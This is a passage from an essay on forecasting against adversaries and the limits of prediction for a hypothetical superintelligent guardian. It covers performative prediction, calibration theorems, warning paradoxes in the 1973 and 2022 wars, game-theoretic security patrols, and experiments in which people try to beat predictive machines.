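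Later work got around such cases by letting the forecaster randomize. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can then always achieve calibration, however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly with the forecast. The forecaster develops a series of prediction rules by trial and error, then picks one at random for each forecast. Against the attacker with a threshold of 0.5, the forecaster can publish 0.499 half the time and 0.501 the other half. The attacker strikes only after the lower figure, so attacks follow half of the forecasts of roughly 50 percent.

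These forecasts are calibrated but almost useless. Their squared error is about 0.25, the same as predicting 50 percent for every coin toss. A test that treated 0.499 and 0.501 as different forecasts would detect the pattern, but the theorem covers tests that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. Perdomo shows more generally that forecasts can pass every such test and still explain none of the variation in outcomes.

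The guarantee also depends on making many forecasts. A forecaster needs at least about 4,800 for the bound in Perdomo's theorem to guarantee, with 95 percent confidence, that its average forecast is within 10 percentage points of the average outcome. Fewer might be enough in practice, but a guardian has far fewer comparable wars to learn from.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extended the approach to cases where people change their own characteristics as well as the outcome, as borrowers do when they rearrange their finances to look safer. They showed that a forecaster can get a stable mixture by using any learning method whose average error comes to match that of the best single model in hindsight, and picking at random among the models it produces along the way. Finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems for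 which nobody knows a fast method, and the mixture avoids that difficulty. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) also allows any reaction, including one with jumps. It aims to reach a stable mixture while putting as few models as possible into use, because chances to see how people respond are scarcer than computing power in this setting.

### Forecasts that depend on the response

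Another solution is to make a separate forecast for each possible response. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a simplified epidemic in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50 percent. Distancing always works, and without it cases always rise, so no single probability is correct. But the forecast "many cases without distancing, few cases with it" is correct whatever the officials decide.

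This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that without this condition, or some further assumption about how people react, a correct forecast may not exist. Unlike a virus, the port's attacker can read the forecast. If he reads "attack without extra guards, no attack with them", he learns that the guardian has noticed him, and he may choose a different port whether or not the first one adds guards.

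Even when the condition holds, ordinary scoring can reward a dishonest forecaster. Suppose a government is choosing between two ceasefire plans and will adopt whichever has the higher forecast chance of lasting. Plan A has a 50 percent chance and plan B has 25 percent. If the forecaster reports this honestly, the government adopts plan A, and the forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it falsely gives plan A 20 percent, the government adopts plan B, which halves the chance of a lasting ceasefire. Only the accurate forecast for plan B is then scored, and the forecaster's expected score improves to 0.19.

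The numbers come from an example by Boeken and colleagues, who also prove that no ordinary scoring rule reliably rewards correct forecasts when the forecaster can influence which response people choose. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well things turn out for the decision-maker, with a small bonus for accuracy. This requires the decision-maker to know roughly how much better the best response is than the others. Another remedy is to compare the forecasts with how often the event occurs after each response, but that again requires repeated cases.

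### The warning paradox

The *warning paradox* occurs when a warning prompts effective action, which removes the evidence that the warning was right. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes it in hospitals that predict which patients will soon be readmitted. A high-risk prediction triggers extra care, the patient stays well at home, and the prediction looks mistaken. Conversely, when a model predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw treatment as a result, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct.

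Suppose a government hires an analyst who it thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. When a good analyst warns of an attack, somebody is planning one 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a bad analyst. The government responds to every warning with measures that stop nine out of ten planned attacks, so an attack follows 8 percent of a good analyst's warnings and 1 percent of a bad analyst's. If she gives a warning and no attack follows, the probability that she is good should fall from 50 percent to only 48 percent. After ten such warnings in a row, it should be about 32 percent. A government that forgot about its own countermeasures would put the probability at 18 percent after the first. If an attack followed her first warning, the probability should rise to 89 percent, so she would earn the most credit when the countermeasures failed.

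With enough similar cases, people can measure what a warning achieved. Farina and Perdomo mention public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and report that the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. Students just above and just below it are presumably almost alike, so the jump shows the effect of the help. But governments rarely face two nearly identical threats of war and respond to only one.

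### Israel in May and October 1973

In the spring of 1973 Israel received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The chief of staff, David Elazar, took the danger seriously, while the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, thought war unlikely. Israel raised its readiness in an alert code-named Blue-White, called up some reservists and sped up the formation of new units. No war came, and Israel ended the alert in August.

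That autumn Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise, and Syria did the same near the Golan Heights. Zeira again thought war unlikely. Israel began large-scale mobilization only on the morning of 6 October, after an Egyptian source had told the head of the Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, that war would begin that day. Egypt and Syria attacked at about two in the afternoon, when most of the reservists Israel depended on were still at home or on their way.

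People still disagree about whether the May alert was false. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wrote in his memoirs that he had never meant to attack in May and had staged the preparations to mislead Israel. According to Sadat, when Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, was asked why he had not mobilized in October, he supposedly replied that Sadat had already made him do it twice, at a cost of ten million dollars each time. But Sadat was writing after the war, when it suited him to claim he had planned everything. The Egyptian general Abdel Ghani el-Gamasy recalled that the planners had listed May as one of three suitable periods for an attack that year. So Sadat may have intended to attack and then postponed, perhaps because Syria wasn't ready or because the American and Soviet leaders were about to meet. Israel's preparations may also have helped dissuade him.

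All of these explanations fit the quiet summer that followed. Zeira's forecast looked better than Elazar's, but it would have looked better even if the alert had prevented a war. Nobody could check whether Egypt would have attacked if Israel had done nothing, because Israel had gone on alert. The alert was also expensive, which made Israel reluctant to repeat it. If Sadat's account is true, he had learned how Israel would react and used this to wear Israel out.

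The May alert was probably not the main cause of the surprise in October. Zeira and his staff believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. They would have believed this even without the alert, although the quiet summer seemed to confirm it. A guardian might have done better by finding out whether Egypt had really ordered an attack in May, but it would have needed access to Egyptian plans to do so, not more computing power.

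### Ukraine in 2022

In the winter of 2021–22 the American and British governments published much of what they expected Russia to do in Ukraine. In December American officials told reporters that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops early in 2022. In January Britain named a Ukrainian politician whom it said Moscow was considering to lead a puppet government. In February the United States described a Russian plan to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext for invasion, and the British defence ministry published a map of possible invasion routes. On 18 February President Joe Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

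Many people had doubted the forecast that Russia would invade Ukraine. In late January 2022 Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained that the warnings were spreading panic and harming the economy. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, later told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought a conquest would cost Russia so much that it would choose another option. Others remembered the mistaken American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. Some press reports gave 16 February as the date of the invasion, and when that day passed without one, Russian officials mocked the forecasts.

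Washington and London partly hoped that publishing their warnings would deter Russia. If it had, the warnings would have looked like a false alarm. They proved correct because they failed to deter the invasion. The Americans forecast Putin's decision to invade much better than its result. Many officials expected Kyiv to fall within days, a serious mistake that was unrelated to publication.

Putin could have made the forecast false by keeping his army at home. Scriven's avoider, who wants above all to defy predictions, would have done so. But Putin wanted to control Ukraine, and defying the forecast would have meant giving that up. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 10 to an attacker, an expected attack is worth 6, and staying at home is worth nothing. He attacks either way, so the reaction function is flat and the published forecast stays correct. If publication lowered the value of attacking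 to −1, he would stay at home, and the forecast would be false because it had prevented the war.

An attacker can defy a forecast of the details much more easily than a forecast of the attack itself. An invasion on Thursday serves him about as well as one on Wednesday, so he can change the date and lose almost nothing. Nobody outside the Kremlin seems to know whether Russia ever planned to invade Ukraine on 16 February 2022, the forecast date. A warning may also teach a government what to hide next time, as happened with India after the United States warned it off a nuclear test in 1995.

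The invasion of Ukraine was also an unusually favourable case for publishing a forecast. Russia needed months to assemble its army in view of satellites, and it had no other way to take Kyiv. A small group that wants to cause as many deaths as possible could switch to another city, month or weapon with little loss. A guardian could probably publish a forecast that such a group intends to attack without making it false, but the group would also learn what to change from a warning precise enough for the police to act on.

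## Guarding against an opponent who randomizes

A group that can easily switch to another city, month or weapon can also choose among them at random. If its leader will pick the city by rolling a die, a guardian that knows everything about his beliefs and habits still cannot predict which city he will attack. Game theory can be used to calculate how well anyone can defend against such an opponent and how much they would gain from better forecasts.

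### Matching pennies

Anna and Ben each put down a coin at the same moment. If the coins match, Anna wins Ben's coin, and if they differ, Ben wins Anna's. If Anna always shows heads, Ben will learn to show tails, and he can learn to beat any other pattern he recognises. But she can toss her coin and show whatever comes up. Ben then wins half the rounds on average, whether he always shows heads, alternates, or tosses his own coin.

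Tossing the coin is a mixed strategy, like the random patrol times the police could use against the burglar. In a contest of pure opposition, the *value* of the game is the average result each side can guarantee whatever the other does. The value of matching pennies is zero, because either player can guarantee breaking even on average by tossing a coin. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every such contest between two players with a finite number of choices has a value, as long as both may randomize.

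Suppose Ben has a perfect model of Anna. It predicts that she will toss her coin, so it forecasts heads with a probability of 50 percent. This is correct, but it doesn't help him win. Still, Anna is only as unpredictable as her coin. A machine that filmed the toss closely enough might be able to calculate how the coin would land, and a program that generates "random" numbers from a starting number is safe only while that number stays secret. Radioactive decay is a better source, because quantum mechanics, as most physicists understand it, gives only probabilities for when an atom will decay. Anna also has to keep the result private until she acts, because if Ben sees the coin first, he can win without forecasting anything.

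If Anna randomizes, she neither wins nor loses on average. But if she knows that Ben shows heads 60 percent of the time, she can show heads every time and gain an average of 20 coins per hundred rounds. A forecast of probabilities is therefore useful when the opponent randomizes badly, as people usually do in experiments.

### Two targets and one guard

Suppose an attacker will strike either a power station, whose loss would cost 100, or a warehouse, whose loss would cost 20. A single guard can protect only one of them, and an attack on the guarded site fails. The attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible, and neither sees the other's choice in advance.

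If the guard always stays at the station, the attacker hits the warehouse and she loses 20 every time. She does better by sometimes guarding the warehouse instead. If she guards the station with probability *p*, she loses 100 × (1 − *p*) on average when he attacks the station and 20 × *p* when he attacks the warehouse. These losses are equal, at about 16.7, when *p* is 5/6. She would lose more if she guarded the station more often, because the attacker would hit the warehouse, or less often, because he would hit the station.

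The attacker can do the same calculation. If he strikes the station with probability *q*, the average loss is 20 × (1 − *q*) when the guard is at the station and 100 × *q* when she is at the warehouse. These are equal when *q* is 1/6. The average loss is then about 16.7 again, which is the value of the game.

| | Attacker strikes the station (1/6) | Attacker strikes the warehouse (5/6) | Average loss |
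|---|---|---|---|
| Guard at the station (5/6) | 0 | 20 | 16.7 |
| Guard at the warehouse (1/6) | 100 | 0 | 16.7 |

A guard with a perfect model of this attacker would forecast a 1/6 chance of an attack on the station. The forecast is correct, but it doesn't help her reduce her loss, which averages 16.7 wherever she stands. If she knew which target he had picked, she could wait there and lose nothing. With 600 such attackers, she could confidently forecast that roughly 100 of them would strike the station. That might help hospitals plan, but she still wouldn't know where to stand on a given night.

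Randomizing also has drawbacks for the attacker. He strikes the warehouse five times out of six, although the station is worth five times as much. He also has to be ready to attack either one, which takes twice the reconnaissance and perhaps two sets of equipment, and this gives the guardian more to detect. If he gets the probabilities wrong, forecasting starts to help the guardian. For example, if the guardian knows that the attacker strikes the station half the time, he can stay there and cut the average loss to 10.

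Imperfect information about the attacker's actual choice also helps. Suppose an informant reports which target he has picked and is right nine times out of ten. If the attacker doesn't know about the informant, the guard can follow every report, and her average loss falls to 3.3. If he does know, he will strike the station more often, about 64 percent of the time, because she loses most there when a report is wrong. She should then follow every report that names the station, but stay at the station after two out of seven reports that name the warehouse. Her average loss is 7.1, so even when the attacker knows about the informant, the reports help her far more than a perfect forecast of his probabilities would.

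She can also reduce the loss without any information, as the table shows. In each row the attacker knows about the change and makes his best response to it.

| Change to the game | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The attacker can see where the guard is standing | 20 |
| No change | 16.7 |
| The guard learns the attacker's probabilities | 16.7 |
| A wall halves the damage at the station | 14.3 |
| A wall halves the damage at the warehouse | 9.1 |
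| A second guard is available half the time | 8.3 |
| An informant is right nine times out of ten | 7.1 |
| The guard learns the attacker's choice, or a second guard is always available | 0 |

A wall around the less valuable warehouse helps more than one around the station because the attacker usually strikes the warehouse. The wall also makes the warehouse less worth striking, so the guard can stay at the station ten times out of eleven.

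### Targets that cannot be replaced

An average loss of 16.7 is a sensible measure if the game repeats and people can rebuild whatever they lose. With the probabilities above, each attack has a 1 in 36 chance of destroying the station, so the chance of losing it at least once in 25 attacks is slightly more than 50%. If nobody could replace the station, that risk would be intolerable whatever the average loss.

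In this model, one irreplaceable target is easy to protect, because the guard can stay there almost all the time. If the station is worth a million instead of 100, she should guard the warehouse only about once in 50,000 times. She then loses almost 20 per attack, nearly all of it in warehouses.

The difficulty comes when several targets are irreplaceable. If the station and the warehouse are both irreplaceable and equally valuable, she can do no better than toss a coin to decide which to guard, and half of all attacks succeed. With 100 such targets and 99 guards, an attacker who picks his target at random succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average, and after 69 attempts there is an even chance that he has succeeded at least once. For a guardian, the targets might be cities, or different pathogens that somebody could release. Even with a perfect model of every attacker, it would face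 these odds unless it observed what each had chosen or had enough guards for every target.

A superintelligence might be very good at supplying more guards, or at building defenses that work wherever the attacker strikes, like the better air filtration Bostrom suggested. Its forecasts of the attackers would then matter much less.

### Two rational players who cannot learn to predict each other

The guard could calculate the attacker's probabilities because she knew what each target was worth to him. If she didn't, she might hope to learn his probabilities by watching him over many rounds. In 2001 the statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that two rational players in such a contest cannot both do this.

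One example is a version of matching pennies in which players A and B win treats. If both show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A shows heads and B shows tails, A buys B a coke, and in the opposite case A buys B a bag of chips. They play once a day, and neither knows how much the other likes each treat or minds paying for it. Each player forecasts the probability that the other will show heads from all their past play, then takes the best action given that forecast.

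Suppose A notices that B has been alternating and forecasts that she will show tails next. A wants to match, so he will certainly show tails. If B is a good forecaster, she foresees this and shows heads, which makes his forecast wrong. The same happens whenever either player's forecast leads to a definite choice. Both can be right only if at least one of them randomizes and the other forecasts the correct probabilities.

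But a strictly rational player randomizes only when both actions are exactly equally good. Suppose B forecasts a 12.7 percent chance that A will show heads. B is indifferent only if her payoffs from the four possible outcomes, weighted by 0.127 and 0.873, balance exactly. Those payoffs could lie anywhere in a continuous range, while the history so far could have led her to only a finite number of forecasts. The probability that any of these forecasts makes her exactly indifferent is therefore zero. So in every round at least one of the players is making a bad forecast.

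This simple argument, which builds on earlier work by the economist James Jordan, assumes that the players don't think ahead. A patient player might accept a loss today in order to learn something or to mislead the other. Foster and Young's theorem covers patient players as well, and the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that both players eventually forecast each other well. What one wins the other nearly loses, and each can secure a result close to zero by tossing a coin, so neither can expect to gain much from then on.
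2. Both must then randomize for many rounds in a row. If either became nearly certain to show heads, the other would foresee it and make a large gain.
3. A player who willingly randomizes for that long must be indifferent between showing heads throughout and showing tails throughout. That is true only for a set of tastes so thin that its probability is zero.

With probability one, then, at least one player never learns to predict the other. A player counts as having learned if the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the real ones shrinks to zero, so occasional mistakes don't matter. The theorem covers any rule for learning from past actions, so unlimited computing power doesn't help. It does require some uncertainty about the other player's payoffs, though a slight amount is enough. If both players know that the prize is one dollar and that each cares only about money,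 both know that the other should toss a coin, and they forecast each other correctly. Young (2007), in *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, calls the result an uncertainty principle for strategic interactions.

Under the theorem, at least one player fails to predict the other, but that player could always be the human. A guardian might forecast a smuggler's choices perfectly while the smuggler never understood the guardian's. The theorem also applies only to players who learn from each other's observed actions, so it excludes information that a guardian could get by reading the attacker's messages or finding out what he valued.

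The contest may also look regular to an outside observer. In *fictitious play*, each player assumes that the other will keep choosing each action as often as he has in the past, and responds to that. In matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then settle at the equilibrium, although neither player's forecast for the next round is any good. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if each starts by giving some probability to the strategy the other is using. John Nachbar replied that this condition is hard to meet, because the players' own best responses tend to be strategies that neither had thought possible.

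The result also doesn't hold for people who are only roughly rational. Someone who is nearly indifferent between two actions may well pick at random, which a strictly rational player in that position never does. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (Foster and Hart, 2018) describes a way of learning that brings players close to equilibrium in almost every round. The players shift gradually from one action to the other as their forecasts change, instead of jumping to whichever is slightly better.

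All these results concern games that repeat indefinitely. A guardian facing a group that will attack only once has no previous rounds to learn from.

### Staying calibrated against an adversary

A forecaster that cannot learn its opponent's probabilities can still build up an impressive record. Suppose it publishes the probability of an attack every day, and always gives the same figure in the same circumstances. An opponent who sees the figure, or works it out, can strike only when it is below 50 percent, as the port's attacker did. Every forecast is then off by at least 50 percentage points. The statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes used such adversaries in 1985 to show that no deterministic forecaster can be sure of staying calibrated.

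In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomizes can always stay calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and whole record, but he has to choose before he sees today's forecast. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes a simple procedure of this kind, which Foster published in 1999. Suppose the forecaster uses only multiples of 10 percent, and attacks have followed 44 of 100 forecasts of 40 percent and 46 of 100 forecasts of 50 percent. The forecasts of 40 have been 4 points too low, and the forecasts of 50 have been 4 points too high. Today the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 40 and 50. If an attack comes, a forecast of 50 improves the record and a forecast of 40 worsens it. If no attack comes, the reverse is true. The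 opponent can't see the coin, so whatever he does is almost as likely to improve the record as to worsen it. With finer steps and a longer record, the forecaster can make the remaining error as small as desired.

*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) gives a short version of a general proof that uses von Neumann's theorem. It treats forecasting as a contest in which the opponent wants the calibration error to be large and the forecaster wants it to be small. If the opponent had to announce his mixed strategy first, the forecaster could calculate the true probability of an attack each day, round it to the nearest permitted figure, and stay close to calibrated. By von Neumann's theorem, it makes no difference who announces his mixed strategy first, so some randomized method must do equally well for a forecaster who doesn't know the opponent's strategy.

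The guarantee takes effect slowly. For more than two decades, the best general bound on the total error grew as the number of forecasts to the power 2/3. Ignoring constant factors, that is 10 percentage points per forecast after 1,000 forecasts and one point after a million. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$*, lowered the power to about 0.663, which gives 9.7 points after 1,000 forecasts. Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant proved in 2021 that an adversary can always make the total grow at least as fast as the number of forecasts to the power 0.528, or nearly 4 points per forecast after 1,000, however much computing power the forecaster has.

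If the opponent sees the result of the forecaster's coin toss before he acts, the guarantee fails, because he can again do the opposite. Foster and Hart avoid this problem with a relaxed test that, like the one in Perdomo's theorem, counts nearly equal forecasts together. Under this test, even a deterministic forecaster can stay calibrated when the opponent sees its forecasts before acting.

Calibration of this kind does not help the guard. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, write that the method involves no actual prediction and suggest calling it "backcasting" instead, since it only balances new errors against old ones. In the game with the station and the warehouse, a forecaster that announced a 1/6 chance of an attack on the station every night would be perfectly calibrated, and the guard would still lose 16.7 per attack.

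The Brier score does expose such a forecaster, as it did the one who said "20 percent" every night about burglaries. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, split the score into a calibration part, which any forecaster can bring close to zero, and a *refinement* part, which measures how well the forecasts sort days of one kind from days of another. They argue that expertise shows in the refinement part. If an attacker rolls a die and strikes the station one time in six, nobody who sees only his past attacks can get a long-run score below 1/6 × 5/6, or about 0.14. A forecaster could score zero only by learning the result of each roll.

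Foster and Vohra describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a fixed number of forecasts and nearly always pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Sandroni proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass any such test with equally high probability by randomizing its forecasts in the right way. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because the forecaster can prepare for a mixture of all the possible tests. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a guardian understands its opponents. Better evidence would come from comparing its Brier score with those of rival forecasters on the same events, or from measuring how much less damage people suffered when they followed its advice.

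### Randomized patrols

Police and other security agencies have used these ideas since 2007. The police at Los Angeles International Airport didn't have enough officers to watch every road and terminal. They knew an attacker could study their routine for weeks and plan around it, so they wanted to randomize it. Pita, Jain and colleagues (2009) describe ARMOR, the program they built to do this, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*. The airport police began using ARMOR in August 2007 to choose when and where to put checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and in November to assign dog patrols to terminals.

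ARMOR treats the problem as a *Stackelberg game*, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other observes it before acting. The police commit to a set of probabilities. The model assumes that the attacker has watched long enough to know these probabilities but doesn't know where the checkpoints will be today. If the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the police lose nothing by committing first. An attacker who knows that the guard is at the station five times out of six still can't do more than 16.7 worth of damage on average. If their interests are not exactly opposed, for example because the attacker also cares about escaping, the police may even gain by committing first. In a small example from Pita and colleagues, doing so raises the police's payoff from 2 to 3.5.

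The program also allows for several types of opponent, such as terrorists, drug smugglers and petty criminals, each with its own goals. The police estimate how likely each type is. Officers can override the schedule, and ARMOR warns them if a change would make it worse.

Computing power does help a defender calculate the best probabilities. Ten teams of air marshals can be distributed over 100 flights in about 17 trillion ways, and the best mix also depends on how different types of opponent would respond. The US Federal Air Marshal Service began piloting a related program, IRIS, in 2009, and the US Coast Guard later used another, PROTECT, to schedule boat patrols. A guardian could presumably solve far larger problems of this kind. But once a defender has found the best mix, more computing cannot lower the loss, which then depends only on the number of guards, the strength of the defenses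 and what the attacker can do.

Evidence that these programs prevent attacks is thin. Pita and colleagues report that the police gave very positive feedback after a six-month trial at the airport, but police satisfaction is a weak measure of safety. Attacks on any one airport are so rare that years without one would prove little about whether ARMOR works. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) warns that the usual evidence in computer science, such as proofs that a solution is optimal, may be largely irrelevant to whether a system works in the field. *Evaluating Deployed Decision-Support Systems for Security* (Tambe, 2012) adds that evaluators can't rely on adversaries to cooperate. The Coast Guard assessed PROTECT by having a team play the attackers. Such a test can reveal a predictable schedule but can't show how many real attackers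 stayed away.

Even in theory, Pita and colleagues claim only that ARMOR makes the best use of a fixed number of officers and dogs, and only if the police have correctly estimated what each target is worth to each type of attacker. Suppose that in the game above the attacker cares about the warehouse three times as much as the guard thinks, perhaps because it belongs to a company he hates. The warehouse is then worth 60 to him, and he will strike it every time, because the guard leaves it unguarded five times out of six. Her average loss is still 16.7, since her mix guarantees that against any attacker. But if she had known his real motive, she could have guarded the warehouse just under 37.5 percent of the time. He would still have struck it, and her loss would have fallen to about 12.5. Guarding it slightly more often would have made him switch to the station, raising her average loss to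 more than 37. Understanding the attacker better helps here because his interests and hers are no longer exactly opposed.

ARMOR also covers only the places in its model. An attacker deterred by one airport's defenses can go to another airport or to a railway station. Some hijackers seem to have turned to other kinds of attack after American airports began screening all passengers in 1973. In November 2013 a gunman walked into Terminal 3 at Los Angeles International Airport and killed a security officer at a screening checkpoint. Randomized patrols leave some places uncovered at any given moment because there are too few officers to cover them all, so the shooting does not prove that such patrols don't work.

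## Experiments in which people try to beat a machine that predicts them

The airport police let a program randomize their patrols. People who try to randomize on their own do it badly, and since the 1950s researchers have measured how badly by having volunteers play against machines that search their choices for patterns. A player who tosses a coin breaks even on average at matching pennies, so a machine that wins clearly more than half of a long series must have found a pattern in its opponent's choices.

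### Matching pennies against a machine

In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, built a machine that played matching pennies, using electrical relays as its memory. *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that it won 5,218 of 9,795 plays, or 53.3 percent. A machine that chose at random would win at least that many in fewer than one in a billion series of the same length.

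*On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) describes how the machine chose its plays. The machine distinguished eight situations, according to whether it had won the play before last, whether it had then switched sides or stayed, and whether it had won the last play. For each situation, a counter showed whether staying or switching would have won more often recently. The counter stopped at three in either direction, so old plays soon lost their influence. If the machine had won its last two plays in a situation, it followed the counter. If it had won one of them, it followed the counter three-quarters of the time. If it had lost both, it chose at random, which limited its losses to a player who had worked out its method.

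Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built a simpler machine at the same laboratories with about half as many relays. It recorded the same facts from the human player's side. Suppose a player has just lost, switched sides and won. The machine checked what she did the last two times she was in that position. If she had stayed both times, it predicted that she would stay again. If she had stayed once and switched once, it chose at random.

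The engineers connected the two machines through a third that acted as umpire, and Shannon's won by about 55 to 45. Breazu and colleagues rebuilt both in software and got almost the same result over games of 100 plays. Hagelbarger's machine was ahead in three of their ten games after 50 plays, but in none after 200. Breazu and colleagues also wrote a program that could find longer patterns, and it beat Shannon's machine by about 57 to 43.

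A longer memory helped, but knowing how Shannon's machine worked would help far more. Suppose a player knows its rule and keeps notes. When she has done the same thing twice running in some situation, the machine predicts she will do it again, so she does the opposite and is certain to win. The next time she is in that situation, her last two choices there differ, so the machine chooses at random and she has an even chance. If she repeats her latest choice, she has two alike again and is certain to win the next one. Certain wins and even chances alternate, so she wins about three plays in four. She can do this because the machine's calculation is small enough to repeat on paper, and Scriven's avoider also needed to be able to repeat the predictor's calculation.

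Tian and colleagues tested a more elaborate program on 30 volunteers. In each round a volunteer chose whether to dig for treasure on the left or the right, and the program chose where to hide it. The program used *cognitive hierarchy theory*, which sorts people by how many steps they reason about an opponent. A player at level 0 expects the treasure to be where it was last time and digs there. A player at level 1 thinks the program expects him to dig in the same place again and will hide the treasure on the other side, so he switches. Each higher level responds to the one below it, but because there are only two sides, the fifth rule is the same as the first. After each round, the four different rules give only two possible predictions, that the player will stay or that he will switch. The program used Bayes's rule to learn how each player moved between levels after wins and losses. Despite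 the theory, it tracked much the same habits as Shannon's relays.

After 150 rounds, 27 of the 30 volunteers were behind the machine. Luck alone would have put about 14 behind. Each volunteer also played 150 rounds against an opponent that chose at random, and those games ended nearly even on average. But the volunteers played for virtual coins, and nobody had told them that one of their opponents was learning from their choices, so the experiment measured their habits when they had little reason to hide them.

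### How predictable people are when they try to be random

In 2016 physicists needed many unpredictable human choices for the BIG Bell Test, a set of experiments on whether particles have definite properties before anyone measures them. *Challenging local realism with human choices* (Abellán, Acín and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 100,000 people supplied 97,347,490 choices between 0 and 1 through an online game. A program tried to predict each player's next choice from the previous ones. Players knew this and tried to beat the program, and they scored better when it failed.

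The participants still left clear patterns. They chose 0 about 52.4 percent of the time, and about 64 percent of their choices differed from the one before, compared with 50 percent for a fair coin. A predictor that always guessed the opposite of the last choice would have been right almost two times in three. The patterns didn't invalidate the physics experiments, because those needed choices that were independent of the particles, and a sequence with patterns can still meet that requirement.

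Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan (2017), in *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?*, asked how well anyone could predict such sequences. They paid people online to repeatedly imagine eight tosses of a fair coin, with 30 seconds for each string. After removing people who kept repeating themselves, they had 21,975 strings from 471 people. These people also alternated slightly too often, with 52.7 percent of tosses differing from the one before. They produced too few long runs, and after tails, heads, tails they chose heads 60 percent of the time.

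There were only 256 possible strings, so the researchers could count how often people wrote each one. These counts give the best possible forecast of the eighth toss from the first seven alone. That forecast had a Brier score of 0.243, compared with 0.250 for always forecasting 50 percent. Two well-known psychological theories scored 0.249, so they achieved only about 15 percent of the possible improvement over the 50 percent forecast.

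A score of 0.243 means that the true probabilities typically differed from 50 percent by about 8 points, so even the best forecaster would guess the eighth toss correctly at most about 58 percent of the time. More computing power cannot improve on this, because the table already contains everything that a stranger's first seven tosses reveal about the eighth. More information about the stranger might help, since the table pooled everybody together and a forecaster with thousands of strings from one person could learn that person's habits. The people whom the researchers removed would presumably have been the easiest to predict.

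It is unclear why players of the BIG Bell game alternated so much more than the people in this study. The game rewarded speed, and people probably fall back on habit when they are in a hurry, but someone planning an attack can take as long as he likes.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Someone trying to avoid being predicted may also want to predict the machine, as a burglar does when he studies patrols. In *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition*, Cross, Brockbank and colleagues (2025) analysed games of rock, paper, scissors in which 218 people each played 300 rounds against one of seven programs. Each program followed a fixed rule 90 percent of the time, such as playing whatever would beat its own previous move. A player who knew the rule could win about nine rounds in ten, compared with one in three by guessing.

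| What the program's next move depended on | Rounds people won |
|---|---|
| One previous move, its own or the player's (four programs) | 58 to 67% |
| Whether it had won, lost or tied the last round (two programs) | 40 and 41% |
| The last result together with its own last change of move (one program) | 34% |

People exploited the simplest rules but did no better than chance against the last one, even though it was also a fixed rule, with secret randomness in only one move out of ten. A guardian could therefore hide a schedule from unaided people without randomizing it perfectly. But an attacker with a computer could use a short program to test every rule of this kind.

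The same researchers gave the task to a program built on a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024. It proposed rules in plain English and checked them against the opponent's moves. It succeeded and failed against mostly the same opponents as the people did. When the researchers described the opponents' rules to it in words, it won more than 80 percent of rounds against six of the seven. Its main difficulty was therefore thinking of the right rule. Generating more guesses of the same sort did not solve this, and the researchers had to get it to consider new kinds of rule. A newer model would probably do better, but a guardian with more computing power could still miss the pattern in somebody's behaviour if it considered only the same kinds of rule.

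When two people play each other, each tries to predict the other and to avoid being predicted. In *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness*, Kim, Ohara and Kurokawa (2026) had nine people play every possible pairing three times, in matches of 300 moves. They measured how irregular each player's sequence was by counting its distinct phrases. No player's count had exceeded 84 against a computer that chose at random. In the matches between people, six of the 216 sequences exceeded 84, and the highest count was 86. The researchers suggest that an opponent who exploits a player's habits can push the player to abandon them.

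The evidence for this is weak. If each of the nine players played three sets against the computer, there were only 27 such sequences, and the highest of 216 would tend to exceed the highest of 27 even if the opponent made no difference. The players also hardly exploited each other's habits. They chose the move that would beat their opponent's most frequent recent move about 34 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent by chance. A player's moves did become somewhat more varied after his opponent countered him this way, most clearly when he had been favouring one move, but the researchers say this doesn't prove cause and effect.

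### A duel with a brain scanner

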